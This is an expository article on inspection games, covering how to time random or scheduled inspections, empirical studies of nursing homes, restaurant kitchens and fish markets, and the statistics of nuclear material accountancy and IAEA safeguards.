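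An inspector needs to know how the harm grows with time before choosing inspection dates. Pollution probably does some harm every day, so the average delay is a reasonable measure. Detection before a deadline makes more sense as a measure if the harm comes all at once when the violator finishes, as with building a bomb.

### Fitting the dates to working hours

A formula that allows inspections at any moment may give a time when nobody will let the inspector into the plant. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of 2:17 on a Sunday morning, and suggest inspecting at the nearest possible time instead.

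Inspecting only during working hours makes little difference when inspections are rare. A plant that knows the inspectors' hours can start polluting on a Friday evening and be sure that nobody will check before Monday, but those two or three days are short compared with an expected delay of 134 days. They matter much more when an inspector makes 52 hidden inspections a year, because Diamond's formula then gives an expected delay of three and a half days.

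The alternative is to build the possible dates into the model. Suppose a single hidden inspection can take place only at the end of a month, from January to November. The same reasoning as before gives these probabilities:

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep–Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | 11% | 12.5% | 14% | 17% | 20% | 6% | 0% |

The expected delay is 4.7 months, compared with 4.4 if the inspector could come at any time. The delay is longer because the inspectee knows the possible inspection dates and can start cheating just after one of them.

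Avenhaus and Krieger know of no exact solution for two or more hidden inspections when there are many possible dates. They recommend Diamond's dates as an approximation, so an inspector who can only come on working days would still start with the continuous formula and round the result.

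## Predictable or random visits

The models so far lead to different conclusions about regular visits. Achim and Knoepfle's inspector, which cannot commit to a policy, does best to visit at regular intervals, while Diamond's, whose visits nobody notices, chooses dates at random. Many regulators, however, can commit by law or by publishing a policy, and the firms they inspect know when inspectors have visited. Whether such a regulator should be predictable depends on what a visit can reveal and what the regulator wants from it.

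### Speed traps and exams

The simplest argument for surprise checks assumes that a check shows only what the inspectee is doing at that moment. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of drivers and police. Police can catch a driver who speeds past them, but they learn nothing about the driver's speed ten miles back. At each point on the road, the driver only has to weigh the gain from speeding against the chance of a patrol there.

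Suppose the penalty factor is 4, so drivers keep to the limit wherever the chance of a patrol is at least one in five. The road is 100 miles long and each patrol car covers one mile. If the police have 20 cars and hide them at random, every mile has a one-in-five chance of a patrol, and nobody speeds. If the police announced the positions, drivers would speed on the 80 miles without a patrol.

If the police have only ten cars and keep their positions secret, the chance of a patrol is one in ten everywhere, so everybody speeds everywhere. Announcing the positions would slow drivers down for ten miles. The police could do better by announcing only that all ten cars are somewhere on a particular 50-mile stretch, which raises the chance there to one in five.

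Lazear applies this to the complaint that high-stakes exams make pupils study only what is on the test. Pupils who learn easily will study the whole syllabus if any of it might come up, so the examiner should keep the questions secret. For pupils who find learning hard, a small chance that a topic will come up is not enough reason to study it. The examiner should tell them exactly what the test requires, and they will learn at least that much.

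Police can also concentrate their checks on certain days. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that crackdowns on randomly chosen days can be part of the best policy for minimising crime. In the example with ten cars, the police could put 20 on the road on half the days, chosen at random, and none on the rest. If drivers know when a crackdown is on, half of them will keep to the limit instead of none.

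### Effort or information

Many violations have effects that a later visit can still detect. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm, such as a school or a care provider, whose quality is either high or low. As in Achim and Knoepfle's model, quality can change only when a random shock arrives, and effort makes high quality more likely after the shock. The public learns the quality only when an inspector visits and publishes the result. The firm faces no fines, but its income depends on its reputation, which is the probability the public assigns to its quality being high.

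Let T be the time until the next inspection, r the discount rate, λ the rate at which shocks arrive, and k the cost of effort relative to the income that depends on reputation. The firm makes full effort if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] ≥ q, where q = k(r + λ)/λ.

The left-hand side measures how much an improvement in quality today will matter at the next inspection. It shrinks as the inspection gets further away, because the firm discounts the future and another shock may change its quality before then.

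Suppose r is 0.05 a year, λ is 0.95 and k is 0.475, so q is 0.5. Regular inspections can then be at most 8.3 months apart. At that spacing, the left-hand side is exactly 0.5 just after a visit, and the firm has barely enough reason to make an effort. A month before the next visit it is 0.92, so the inspector is paying for a much stronger incentive than it needs.

Random visits avoid this waste if their hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an inspection comes now, given that it has not come yet. When it is constant, a firm that last saw an inspector a year ago is no more likely to see one tomorrow than a firm that saw one yesterday. The lowest constant rate that keeps the firm working is

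m* = (r + λ) · q/(1 − q).

In the example, m* is 1, so inspectors come once every 12 months on average instead of once every 8.3. Varas and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest policy for a regulator that cares only about effort.

A regulator may also want the results for their own sake, for instance to steer pupils towards better schools. A second visit the day after the first would then be a waste, because the regulator already knows the result. Its knowledge goes out of date as shocks arrive, and eventually a new inspection is worth paying for. If firms would make an effort anyway, the regulator should inspect at fixed intervals.

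When effort and information both matter, the best policy can combine predictable and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects a certain share of firms immediately and puts the rest on a list, from which it draws at random at the rate m*. The table applies the formulas of Varas and colleagues to the same example.

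| Length of holiday | Share of firms inspected as soon as it ends | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12 months |
| 3 months | 28% | 11.6 months |
| 6 months | 65% | 10.2 months |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 8.3 months |

The three-month holiday rules out nearly all of the visits that would give the regulator no new information, and it requires only about 4% more inspections than a purely random policy.

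Varas and colleagues find that a regulator who values information should inspect on fixed dates when inspections are cheap and at random when they are expensive. They summarise Lazear as recommending the opposite, that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly. The two models deal with different problems. Lazear's police have too few cars to deter everybody, so they settle for deterring drivers on part of the road. Varas and colleagues require full effort from firms at all times, so a regulator with expensive inspections chooses the timing that achieves this with the fewest visits. When inspections are cheap, the regulator makes so many to gather information that firms have enough reason to work even if they know the dates.

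Regulators use both predictable and random inspections. American aviation rules prescribe some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, which makes sense if the main purpose is to find faults before they cause an accident. Varas and colleagues also cite a field experiment with random workplace safety inspections in the United States, in which injury rates fell by 9.4% compared with uninspected firms. This is evidence that inspections work, but not that random ones work better than scheduled ones.

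The inspector may also be able to choose what kind of evidence to collect. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, Wong (2022) finds that an employer with this choice should still monitor at random, and that the signals of poor work that lead to dismissal should become rarer and more precise the longer an employee stays.

### When a visit uncovers past shirking

In that model, a firm that has neglected its work can still be in good condition when the inspector arrives, because a later shock may have restored its quality. An auditor who goes through a year of accounts is more likely to detect past neglect. Ian Ball and Jan Knoepfle analyse this kind of inspection in *Should the timing of inspections be predictable?*. *Midterm Review* (2026), another economics paper, lists it as under revision for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

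In their model, an inspectee works on a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Breakthroughs arrive at rate λG while it works, and breakdowns arrive at rate λB while it shirks. The inspector commits in advance to a policy for timing visits. Each visit exposes any past shirking, and an inspectee who is caught loses the project. The inspectee's expected payoff is U1 if it always works and U0 if it always shirks and is never checked. U0 is larger than U1, so the inspector needs visits to keep the inspectee working.

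If work mainly brings breakthroughs (λG > λB), the inspector should visit at regular intervals. This case fits a start-up whose investors want to know that the founder is spending their money on research. If work mainly prevents breakdowns (λB > λG), the inspector should visit at random times, with a constant hazard rate. The paper's examples are a guard at a nuclear plant and a bank that has to control its risks.

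The reason is that shirking changes how long the project lasts. A founder who shirks makes no breakthrough, so the project continues and the founder will probably still be there when the inspector arrives, even if the visit is a long way off. A guard who shirks may cause an accident long before a distant visit, so the prospect of losing the job at that visit is a weak threat, and the guard has much more to fear from an early one.

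Comparing a certain visit after one year with a coin toss between an earlier visit and no visit shows the difference. A visit planned for time t costs the inspector e^(−(λG+r)t) on average, because an honest inspectee may finish first, and a shirker loses U0 · e^(−(λB+r)t) on average. The paper illustrates the breakthrough and breakdown cases with U0 = 2. In the breakthrough case, λG + r is 2 and λB + r is 1, and in the breakdown case these values are reversed. In the table, the earlier date is set so that the coin toss and the certain visit have the same average cost to the inspector.

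| | Earlier date in the coin toss | Shirker's loss from the certain visit | Shirker's loss from the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work brings breakthroughs | 0.65 years | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Work prevents breakdowns | 0.31 years | 0.27 | 0.54 |

At the same cost, the predictable visit deters the founder more than the random one, while the random visit deters the guard twice as much as the predictable one. The founder and the guard have the same attitude to risk and the same patience, and differ only in how long a project lasts when they neglect it.

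By this reasoning, the plant's inspector would tend to come either almost at once or not at all. But once the early date had passed, the guard would know that no inspection was coming and could shirk from then on. Only a constant hazard rate gives the guard exactly enough reason to work at every moment.

The best interval τ* for regular visits and the best hazard rate γ* for random ones are given by

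e^(−(λB+r)τ*) = (U0 − U1)/U0 and γ* = (λB + r)(U0 − U1)/U1.

The paper's illustrations set U1 at 5/4. In the breakthrough case, the right-hand side of the first formula is then 0.375, and τ* is about 0.98 years. That figure assumes that an inspectee who starts to shirk continues until the visit. But with these numbers, working yields 2.5 a year and shirking yields 2, so shirking is tempting only because it keeps the project going. A shirker who knows that the visit will end the project anyway would go back to work for the last three months. To deter this too, the inspector has to visit slightly more often, about every 0.95 years.

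In the breakdown case, γ* is 1.2 a year, so a visit comes every ten months on average. Regular visits would have to come every six months and would cost 32% more. In the breakthrough case, the best random policy would cost 70% more than regular visits, because many of its visits would come early, to projects that were about to succeed anyway. (Both comparisons count only visits that take place before the project ends, and discount later ones.)

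If λG and λB are equal, regular and random visits cost the same. This is surprising because in Lazear and Varas, random visits were strictly better at motivating effort. In those models the inspectee decides at each moment whether effort is worthwhile, so overly strong incentives in one month cannot make up for weak ones in another. In this model, a single lapse means failing the next check. The inspectee is most tempted just after a visit, when the punishment is furthest away, so deterring shirking then deters it for the whole interval. Part of the case for random visits therefore assumes that an inspection shows only the present state.

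### Weak evidence and late repairs

In a second version of the model, an inspector who looks for past shirking may miss it. Shirking leaves evidence at a rate δ, and the inspectee fails only if there is evidence to find. If δ is 5 a year, someone who has shirked for a month has a 34% chance of having left evidence, which rises to 92% after six months. A visit soon after another is therefore nearly useless, which gives the inspector a reason to space visits out. In this version, regular visits are best even for some jobs that consist mainly of preventing breakdowns.

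If shirking raises the risk of a breakdown enough, the best policy is again partly random. Each visit begins an interval in which no inspector comes. Its length τ̂ satisfies

e^(−δτ̂) = (λB − λG)/(λB − λG + δ).

In the breakdown example with δ = 5, the interval lasts a little over four months. About two-thirds of visits come exactly when it ends, and the rest come at random afterwards, at a rate of 2.2 a year. The policy has the same form as the "holiday" of Varas and colleagues, but their regulator waits until there is something new to learn about quality, while this inspector waits until a shirker would have left some evidence. The more reliably shirking leaves evidence, the shorter the interval, and there is no interval if every check is perfect.

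The inspectee may also be able to repair the damage before a visit. A pupil can cram before an exam, and a restaurant can scrub its kitchen the night before an announced inspection. If a short burst of work can remove most of the evidence of shirking, random visits are best, because an inspectee that knows the date can concentrate its effort just before it.

### Nursing homes between inspections

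Researchers can seldom measure how inspectees behave when no inspector is there, because the inspections are usually the only record. American nursing homes are an exception. They report staff hours from their payrolls for every day, and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, records when patients die. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used these records to follow the homes from one inspection to the next. (The paper first appeared in 2025, and the figures come from the revision of May 2026.)

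Federal law requires an unannounced inspection of each home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. A team of up to five inspectors typically stays for almost five days and can cite the home for more than 200 kinds of violation. Homes aren't told the date in advance, but 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. The hazard rate, which is the chance of an inspection in a given week if none has happened since the last one, stays near zero until about week 35 and then climbs steeply.

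Gandhi and colleagues measured effort with an index that combines several kinds of staff hours and how rarely a home restrains patients, physically or with antipsychotic drugs. They compared each home with itself at different points in the cycle, and adjusted for changes that affected all homes in the same week. The staffing records cover 2017 to 2019, and the patient records 2013 to 2019.

Effort jumps during the inspection and stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check whether the home has corrected its violations. It is lowest in the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection becomes likely. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks follow the same pattern. A one-standard-deviation increase in effort goes with 5.4% lower mortality, though effort rises by at most about 0.15 standard deviations before an inspection.

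Homes might produce such a pattern by admitting healthier patients when they expect an inspector. To test this, the researchers predicted each patient's survival from information recorded before admission, and found that the prediction hardly changed over the cycle. They also found that homes raise their effort sooner in states with shorter inspection cycles, as expected if homes respond to the risk of inspection. The survival pattern looks similar when the researchers follow patients for up to a year, so the extra care does more than postpone deaths by a few weeks.

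These results come from historical records. To estimate what would happen if inspections were timed differently, Gandhi and colleagues built a model in which each home weighs the cost of effort this week against the chance that inspectors will come and find violations. They fitted it to the observed effort and inspection results, then simulated other schedules with the same number of inspections. In the table, 100% information would mean the regulator always knew a home's current quality exactly.

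| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's average information |
|---|---|---|
| Present pattern | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |
| Fixed date every 53 weeks | 771 | 56.3% |

Unpredictable timing saves 92 more lives a year than the present pattern, an increase of 10%, but gives the regulator 2.7% less information. The regulator could save as many lives by making 10% more inspections without changing their predictability, but it would have to pay for them. Unpredictable timing helps because effort rises sharply with the first few percentage points of weekly inspection risk and less with further increases. A steady risk of about 2% a week therefore produces more effort than eight months of almost no risk followed by a high risk.

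The loss of information is small because inspection results go out of date quickly. By the model's estimates, half of a change in a home's quality has faded after about 13 weeks, so by the middle of the present cycle the regulator knows little beyond the home's long-run average. Fixed inspection dates would add little to that knowledge. The regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at 62 lives a year to prefer the present pattern to unpredictable visits.

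No regulator has tried the unpredictable schedule, so the figure of 92 lives is a prediction. Its range of 88 to 96 allows for error in the estimated parameters but not for mistakes in the model. A weekly risk of 2% is at least within the range that homes already experience. The law is a bigger obstacle. With the same one-in-53 chance every week, about 29% of homes would go more than 15 months without an inspection, and about 14% more than two years, so Congress would have to drop the 15-month limit. It might find that hard to explain to the families of patients in a home that no inspector had visited for two years. Keeping the limit but spreading inspections more evenly over the months before it would presumably achieve part of the gain.

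Gandhi and colleagues also plotted hazard rates for other American inspections, covering mines, public housing, New York restaurants, and makers of food, drugs and tobacco products. In every case, the time since the last inspection helps to predict the next one. Whether surprise inspections would help as much there depends on how quickly those inspected can adjust, and a mine that has put off major repairs cannot catch up as fast as a nursing home. In the nursing-home model, only a quarter of a home's accumulated effort carries over from one week to the next, so effort just before an inspection counts for far more than effort months earlier.

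### Kitchens and fish markets

Food inspections in Los Angeles County show the effect of even a short warning. Many hotels, grocery stores and food courts there contain several separate food businesses. Inspectors sometimes check more than one of them on the same day, and once they start on the first, the others can anticipate a visit. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) compares how the same businesses did on these days and on days when the inspector checked no other business in the building. The data cover 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses between October 2015 and March 2018.

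When a business was the only one inspected, inspectors found 7.75% more violations and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. Businesses averaged 3.6 violations on shared days, so the difference is about one extra violation in every four inspections. The effect of surprise may be larger, because the first business inspected on a shared day has no warning either. But inspectors may also look harder when they have only one kitchen to check. Makofske shows that the result does not depend on how the business did at its previous inspection, but this does not rule out more thorough inspections as an explanation.

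Makofske (2021), in *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*, studied the same practice in Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping malls. Restaurants there received 30% more citations for critical violations when the inspector came to them first, according to Colgate University's *Makofske Publishes in Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*. Some of this difference, too, could come from inspectors being fresher at the start of a visit.

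A rule change in Arizona makes it easier to separate the effect of advance warning from that of a less thorough inspection. From May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County inspected the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call at prearranged times. Because a camera could easily miss things that an inspector in the room would notice, *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) focuses on five violations that inspectors detect by tests in both formats. After accounting for earlier levels, video inspections found 53% fewer of these violations than on-site inspections elsewhere in the county at the time. The decrease disappeared when inspectors next visited the same kitchens in person.

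Those return visits also found 28% more violations of all kinds than the kitchens had averaged before the change. The increase suggests that the kitchens had become less careful because they no longer expected surprise visits. If the video calls had only hidden the usual violations, the number should have returned to its old level.

Predictable visits can also teach people how to hide violations. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports on a ban on selling hake. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and some more often than others. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. Frequent visits on a predictable schedule gave vendors more chances to learn the inspectors' routine, although the frequency should otherwise have made the ban harder to evade. Freezing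 the fish, another way around the ban, rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second in the markets with predictable visits.

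## Measurement error, false alarms and nuclear safeguards

An inspector at a fish market either finds hake or doesn't, but inspectors at a nuclear plant seldom see a violation directly. They count, weigh and analyse some of the material, compare the results with the plant's records, and decide whether any discrepancy means someone has taken material or only that the measurements are slightly off.

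Statisticians treat such a decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the inspectee has complied, and the alternative is that it has committed a violation. The inspector can make two kinds of error. A missed detection is a violation that the check fails to expose, and its probability, β, is 1 minus the detection probability. A false alarm, which has probability α, is a check that reports a violation when there was none.

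The inspectee decides how much material to take, from where and when, and will prefer whatever makes the data look most like compliance. In a drug trial, by contrast, nobody chooses how well the drug works in order to mislead the statistician. In their 2002 survey, Avenhaus and colleagues give the inspectee's choice as the reason why the test becomes a game. The inspector has to judge every possible test by the violation it is most likely to miss, rather than by a typical one.

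### Checking a sample of containers

The simplest case has no false alarms. A plant stores 100 containers of plutonium, and the state has replaced the contents of five with something harmless. An inspector who opens a container can tell for certain whether the contents are genuine. If the inspector opens 45 containers chosen at random, 55 stay closed. The first falsified container is among those 55 with probability 55/100. If it is, the second is among them too with probability 54/99, and so on. The chance that all five escape is

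(55 · 54 · 53 · 52 · 51)/(100 · 99 · 98 · 97 · 96) = 0.046,

so the detection probability is about 95%. For N items, of which r are false and the inspector checks n, the general formula is

detection probability = 1 − C(N − n, r)/C(N, r).

Inspectors usually start from the detection probability they want and need to know how many items to check. Each false item escapes with a probability of roughly 1 − n/N, so all r escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk β gives the sample-size rule

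n ≈ N · (1 − β^(1/r)).

For 100 containers, five of them falsified, and a β of 5%, the rule gives 45.07. By the exact formula, 45 checks are enough and 44 are slightly too few. The inspector would have to open 95 containers if the state needed to falsify only one, but 13 if it needed to falsify 20.

The number of containers an inspector must open grows with the size of the store, because a state that wants a bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium, however much is stored. If the store held 10,000 containers and the state needed only five, the inspector would have to open about 4,500 for a 95% chance of detecting the theft. A quality engineer would expect the sample size to stay the same, because if 5% of a large batch of light bulbs are faulty, 59 random tests will find a faulty one with a probability of 95%, whether the batch holds 10,000 bulbs or a million.

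The number r therefore depends on how much material concerns the inspector. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg. If each container holds 1.6 kg, the state must empty five to obtain that amount. In general, r is M/x, where M is the significant quantity and x is the amount in one container. The IAEA has long used the sample-size rule in this form.

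The same rule also works when a plant stores material in containers of different sizes. Suppose there are 100 large containers with 2 kg each and 400 small ones with 0.5 kg each. To obtain 8 kg, the state must empty four large containers or sixteen small ones. For a β of 5%, the rule requires checking 53 large containers (53%) and 69 small ones (17%). If the state takes half the material from each group, it must empty two large containers and eight small ones, and its chance of escaping detection is again about 5%. So the state gains nothing by choosing one group over the other or by mixing them. The inspector with two nuclear plants achieved the same indifference by visiting the larger one more often.

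A state can also take a little from every container. Removing 80 g from each of 100 containers that hold 1.6 kg of plutonium apiece yields a significant quantity too, and every item in any sample would be falsified. But each container would be only 5% short, so all of them would pass a quick test that only confirms the presence of plutonium. IAEA inspectors therefore combine quick tests on many items with precise measurements on a few.

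In a game without false alarms, Avenhaus shows that a state will comply if the detection probability is above 1/(1 + b), the same threshold as in the single encounter. With a penalty factor b of 4, the threshold is 20%, and opening five of the 100 containers gives a detection probability of 23%. The other 40 checks raise it to 95%, which protects against a mistaken estimate of b. At 95%, any state is deterred if the penalty for getting caught exceeds about a nineteenth of the gain from success.

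### Comparing the books with the stock

Much of the material in a nuclear plant is in tanks and pipes, where nobody can count it. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) starts from the principle that material entering a defined area must either still be there or have left. *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards* (Pillay) describes the measurements, records and reports used in practice, and the physical inventories that verify that the material is present.

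The accountant starts with the opening stock, adds receipts and subtracts shipments. This gives the book stock, the amount that ought to be there. Subtracting the closing stock that the plant has actually measured leaves the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, describe material unaccounted for (MUF) as a performance index that safeguards inspectors use as a signal of diversion, the treaty term for taking nuclear material out of peaceful use. Suppose a plant begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and then measures a closing stock of 215 kg. By the books, the stock should be 220 kg, so the MUF is 5 kg.

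With perfect measurements, 5 kg would be missing. But every quantity in the balance is measured with some error, and the variances of independent errors add. If the standard deviation is 2 kg for each of the two stock measurements and 1 kg for receipts and shipments together, the variance of the MUF is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and its standard deviation σ is 3 kg. An honest plant would then report a MUF of 5 kg or more about one year in twenty.

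The inspector sets a threshold s and raises an alarm if the MUF exceeds it. If the errors follow the normal distribution, the false alarm probability α determines the threshold, and the two together determine the chance of detecting a diversion of size M:

s = σ · U(1 − α), detection probability = Φ(M/σ − U(1 − α)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and U its inverse. The table applies these formulas to a diversion of 8 kg.

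| False alarm probability | Threshold | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.0 kg | 63% |
| 5% | 4.9 kg | 85% |
| 10% | 3.8 kg | 92% |
| 20% | 2.5 kg | 97% |

Unless the measurements improve, the inspector can miss fewer diversions only by falsely accusing more plants. The MUF of 5 kg would trigger an alarm if the false alarm probability were set at 5%, but not at 1%.

This trade-off depends only on the ratio M/σ, which falls as plants grow. Measurement errors tend to increase with the amount of material processed, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the standard deviation of its MUF is 1% of that, or 80 kg, a test with a false alarm probability of 5% detects a diversion of 8 kg only 6% of the time. Raising alarms at random 5% of the time would detect it almost as often. Accountancy alone cannot protect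 such a plant, whatever test the inspector applies, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved the material.

### What a false alarm costs

In a zero-sum game, one side's loss is the other's gain, but a false alarm hurts both. The plant may have to stop work while inspectors search for material that was never missing, and the inspectorate pays for the search and loses some credibility. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the game is then no longer zero-sum, even if the model leaves out the possibility that the inspectee complies. The inspector has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed violation.

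Avenhaus and Zamir analyse a game in which the inspector always has the data and chooses only when to raise an alarm. The next table uses the payoffs of the single encounter but subtracts 1 from each side's payoff for a false alarm. The inspector's payoff comes first.

| | State complies | State diverts |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | −10, +1 |
| Alarm | −1, −1 | −3, −4 |

Complying gives the state an average payoff of −α, because of false alarms, and diverting gives it β − 4(1 − β), or 5β − 4. The state is indifferent between the two when β = (4 − α)/5. The inspector can choose α, but the quality of the measurements then determines β. If σ is 8 kg and the state would take 8 kg, it is indifferent only when the false alarm probability is about 3.5%. The threshold is then 14.5 kg and the detection probability 21%.

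With a penalty factor of 4, a detection probability of about 20% suffices to deter diversion. The inspector can therefore ignore any discrepancy up to 14.5 kg, even though 8 kg is enough for a bomb. A lower threshold would cause more false alarms without preventing any more diversions.

In equilibrium the state also diverts material, with a probability of 3.7% according to Avenhaus and Zamir's formula. It cannot always comply, because the inspector would then attribute every discrepancy to measurement error and never raise an alarm, so the state could divert safely. The inspector's average payoff is −0.35.

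Avenhaus shows how the inspector can avoid this by credibly announcing a false alarm probability. If the inspector commits itself to 3.5% or slightly more, the state complies, and the inspector's only loss is from false alarms, about 0.035 on average. This is again the advantage of inspector leadership, but where Maschler's inspector has to make visits it knows will find nothing, this one has to investigate alarms it knows are false, since every alarm is false when the state complies. A written rule that any MUF above the threshold leads to an investigation probably helps, because it prevents an official who trusts the plant from quietly dropping the case.

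Avenhaus and Zamir also show that statisticians can do most of their work without knowing the payoffs. Once the false alarm probability α is fixed, the inspector wants the test with the highest detection probability, and the state wants the pattern of diversion with the lowest. This part of the problem is zero-sum, and its solution depends only on the measurement errors. The payoffs affect only the choice of α and how often the state diverts. An inspectorate can therefore set α as a matter of policy, at 5% for example, and leave the design of the test to its statisticians.

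### One balance or several

So far the plant has drawn up one balance a year, so a state that took 8 kg of plutonium in January could have a bomb before anybody looked at the books. More frequent balances could reveal the loss sooner, but they can also make it less likely to be detected at all. Avenhaus and Spannagel (1997), in *Tritium Accountancy and Unmeasurable Inventories in Fusion Reactors*, state as a general rule that a single balance for the whole period and the whole plant is best for overall detection, except in special cases.

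Suppose the plant with a standard deviation of 3 kg also takes stock in the middle of the year and draws up two balances. Each half-year balance contains two stock measurements, like the annual one, and only the error in receipts and shipments is smaller, so the standard deviation falls only to 2.9 kg. But if the state takes 4 kg in each half, each balance is missing only half of the 8 kg taken over the year. In the table, the inspector tests each balance separately and sets the thresholds so that an honest plant has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm during the year.

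| Balances per year | Detection probability, 8 kg spread evenly over the year | Detection probability by the end of the period, 8 kg taken in one period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% |
| 12 | below 10% | 57% |

Monthly balances give a better than even chance of discovering a sudden theft within a month, which an annual balance cannot do, but they are almost useless against a state that takes two-thirds of a kilogram every month.

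The inspector could do better by combining the two half-year balances than by testing them separately. According to Avenhaus and Zamir, the best combination is the sum of all the balances if the state spreads its diversion in the way that is worst for the inspector. The closing stock of each period is the opening stock of the next, so it is added once, subtracted once and cancels out. This leaves the annual balance, which does not depend on the mid-year measurement.

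Throwing away a good measurement would be wasteful if the inspector knew when the state was going to divert material, but the state can choose the timing. A test that gives more weight to the first balance has a 93% chance of detecting an 8 kg diversion in the first half of the year, but only a 43% chance if the state waits until the second half. The annual balance has an 85% chance in both cases, because it doesn't depend on when the material left. Any weighting that does better than the annual balance against one pattern of diversion does worse against another.

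Under the formula in Avenhaus and Zamir's theorem, a state that wants to make its diversion as hard to detect as possible over several equal periods takes more in the first and last periods than in those between. This is because the measurement errors in the year's opening and closing stock are the ones that don't cancel. With two equal periods, the state takes half in each.

Dividing a plant into several zones, each with its own balance, has a similar effect. It helps to locate a loss, but Avenhaus and Spannagel find that it lowers the chance of noticing one. They studied tritium in fusion laboratories, where no state is trying to divert anything, so they treat the technical system as the opponent and assume that losses occur in the pattern hardest to detect. An engineer can apply Diamond's inspection dates to machines in much the same way.

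An inspector who wants some early warning can compromise by testing the running total from the start of the year after every stocktaking. Avenhaus and Spannagel expect this to work better than separate tests against slow losses, because each test includes everything missing so far. Separate tests are better at showing in which period a sudden loss occurred. Repeated tests also create more chances of a false alarm when nothing has been diverted, so each test needs a higher threshold. The best choice depends on how much an earlier warning is worth, and Avenhaus and Spannagel doubt that anyone can estimate this in practice. They recommend simulating how methods that have worked in other areas, such as industrial quality control, respond to different patterns of loss.

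Avenhaus and Zamir included the value of early detection in a two-period model, in which the state can also abandon its plan halfway if the first balance looks suspicious. The inspector raises an alarm after the first period if the material unaccounted for (MUF) is above a threshold, and the larger the first MUF, the less it tolerates in the second period. The state completes its diversion only if the first MUF is small enough. If it has already taken more, it will continue after a larger first MUF, because it has less left to take. Even for two periods, they could solve the equations only numerically. If early detection has no value and the state cannot retreat, the inspector usually waits until the end and tests the sum of the two MUFs.

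### Goals and visits at the IAEA

Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, safeguards aim to provide timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection. Avenhaus (1984), in *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, expressed these aims statistically as a high probability of detection and a short expected detection time. The results on subdivided balances show that these two goals can conflict.

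For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, these conversion times range from seven days for metallic plutonium to one year for low enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors. The critical time in the deadline games comes from these estimates.

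Inspectors have corresponding targets, called timeliness goals. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025). The goal is also a month for fresh plutonium, three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for low enriched uranium. A month is longer than the seven days needed for metallic plutonium, so even an inspectorate that always met its goal might be too late in the worst case.

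The IAEA combines material balances with other checks to meet a one-month goal, because monthly balances alone could easily miss a slow diversion. A plant typically takes a full inventory about once a year, and inspectors verify it and evaluate the balance. In interim inspections between inventories, they count items and check seals and camera recordings. These checks avoid the accumulated errors of a material balance and work best for material that stays in one place.

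Inspectors who visit a fuel factory on fixed dates can verify only the material there on those dates, so they miss any shipment that arrives and leaves between visits. The IAEA therefore makes short-notice random inspections. At some factories, the operator must also record each delivery in a secure electronic "mailbox" and keep the material on site for an agreed time. The operator thus commits to a figure before it knows whether an inspector will come to check it.

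Suppose the agreed time is five working days and inspectors make six random visits a year. If the visits do not overlap, they cover 30 of about 250 working days, or 12% of all deliveries. A state that needs to falsify only one delivery has an 88% chance of escaping. If it has to falsify ten deliveries at different times of the year, inspectors have a 72% chance of being able to check at least one of them. The scheme is therefore well suited to low enriched uranium, because a bomb-maker would need a great deal of it.

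The IAEA uses unannounced inspections at some enrichment plants, where a state might rearrange the centrifuges to produce highly enriched uranium. Inspectors need to get from the gate to the centrifuge hall quickly, because a long delay could give the state time to hide a change in the pipework.

According to the IAEA, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states, or a little over two per location. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 in 191 states in 2025. It also lists nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and over 24,000 verified seals, so much of the monitoring takes place without an inspector present.

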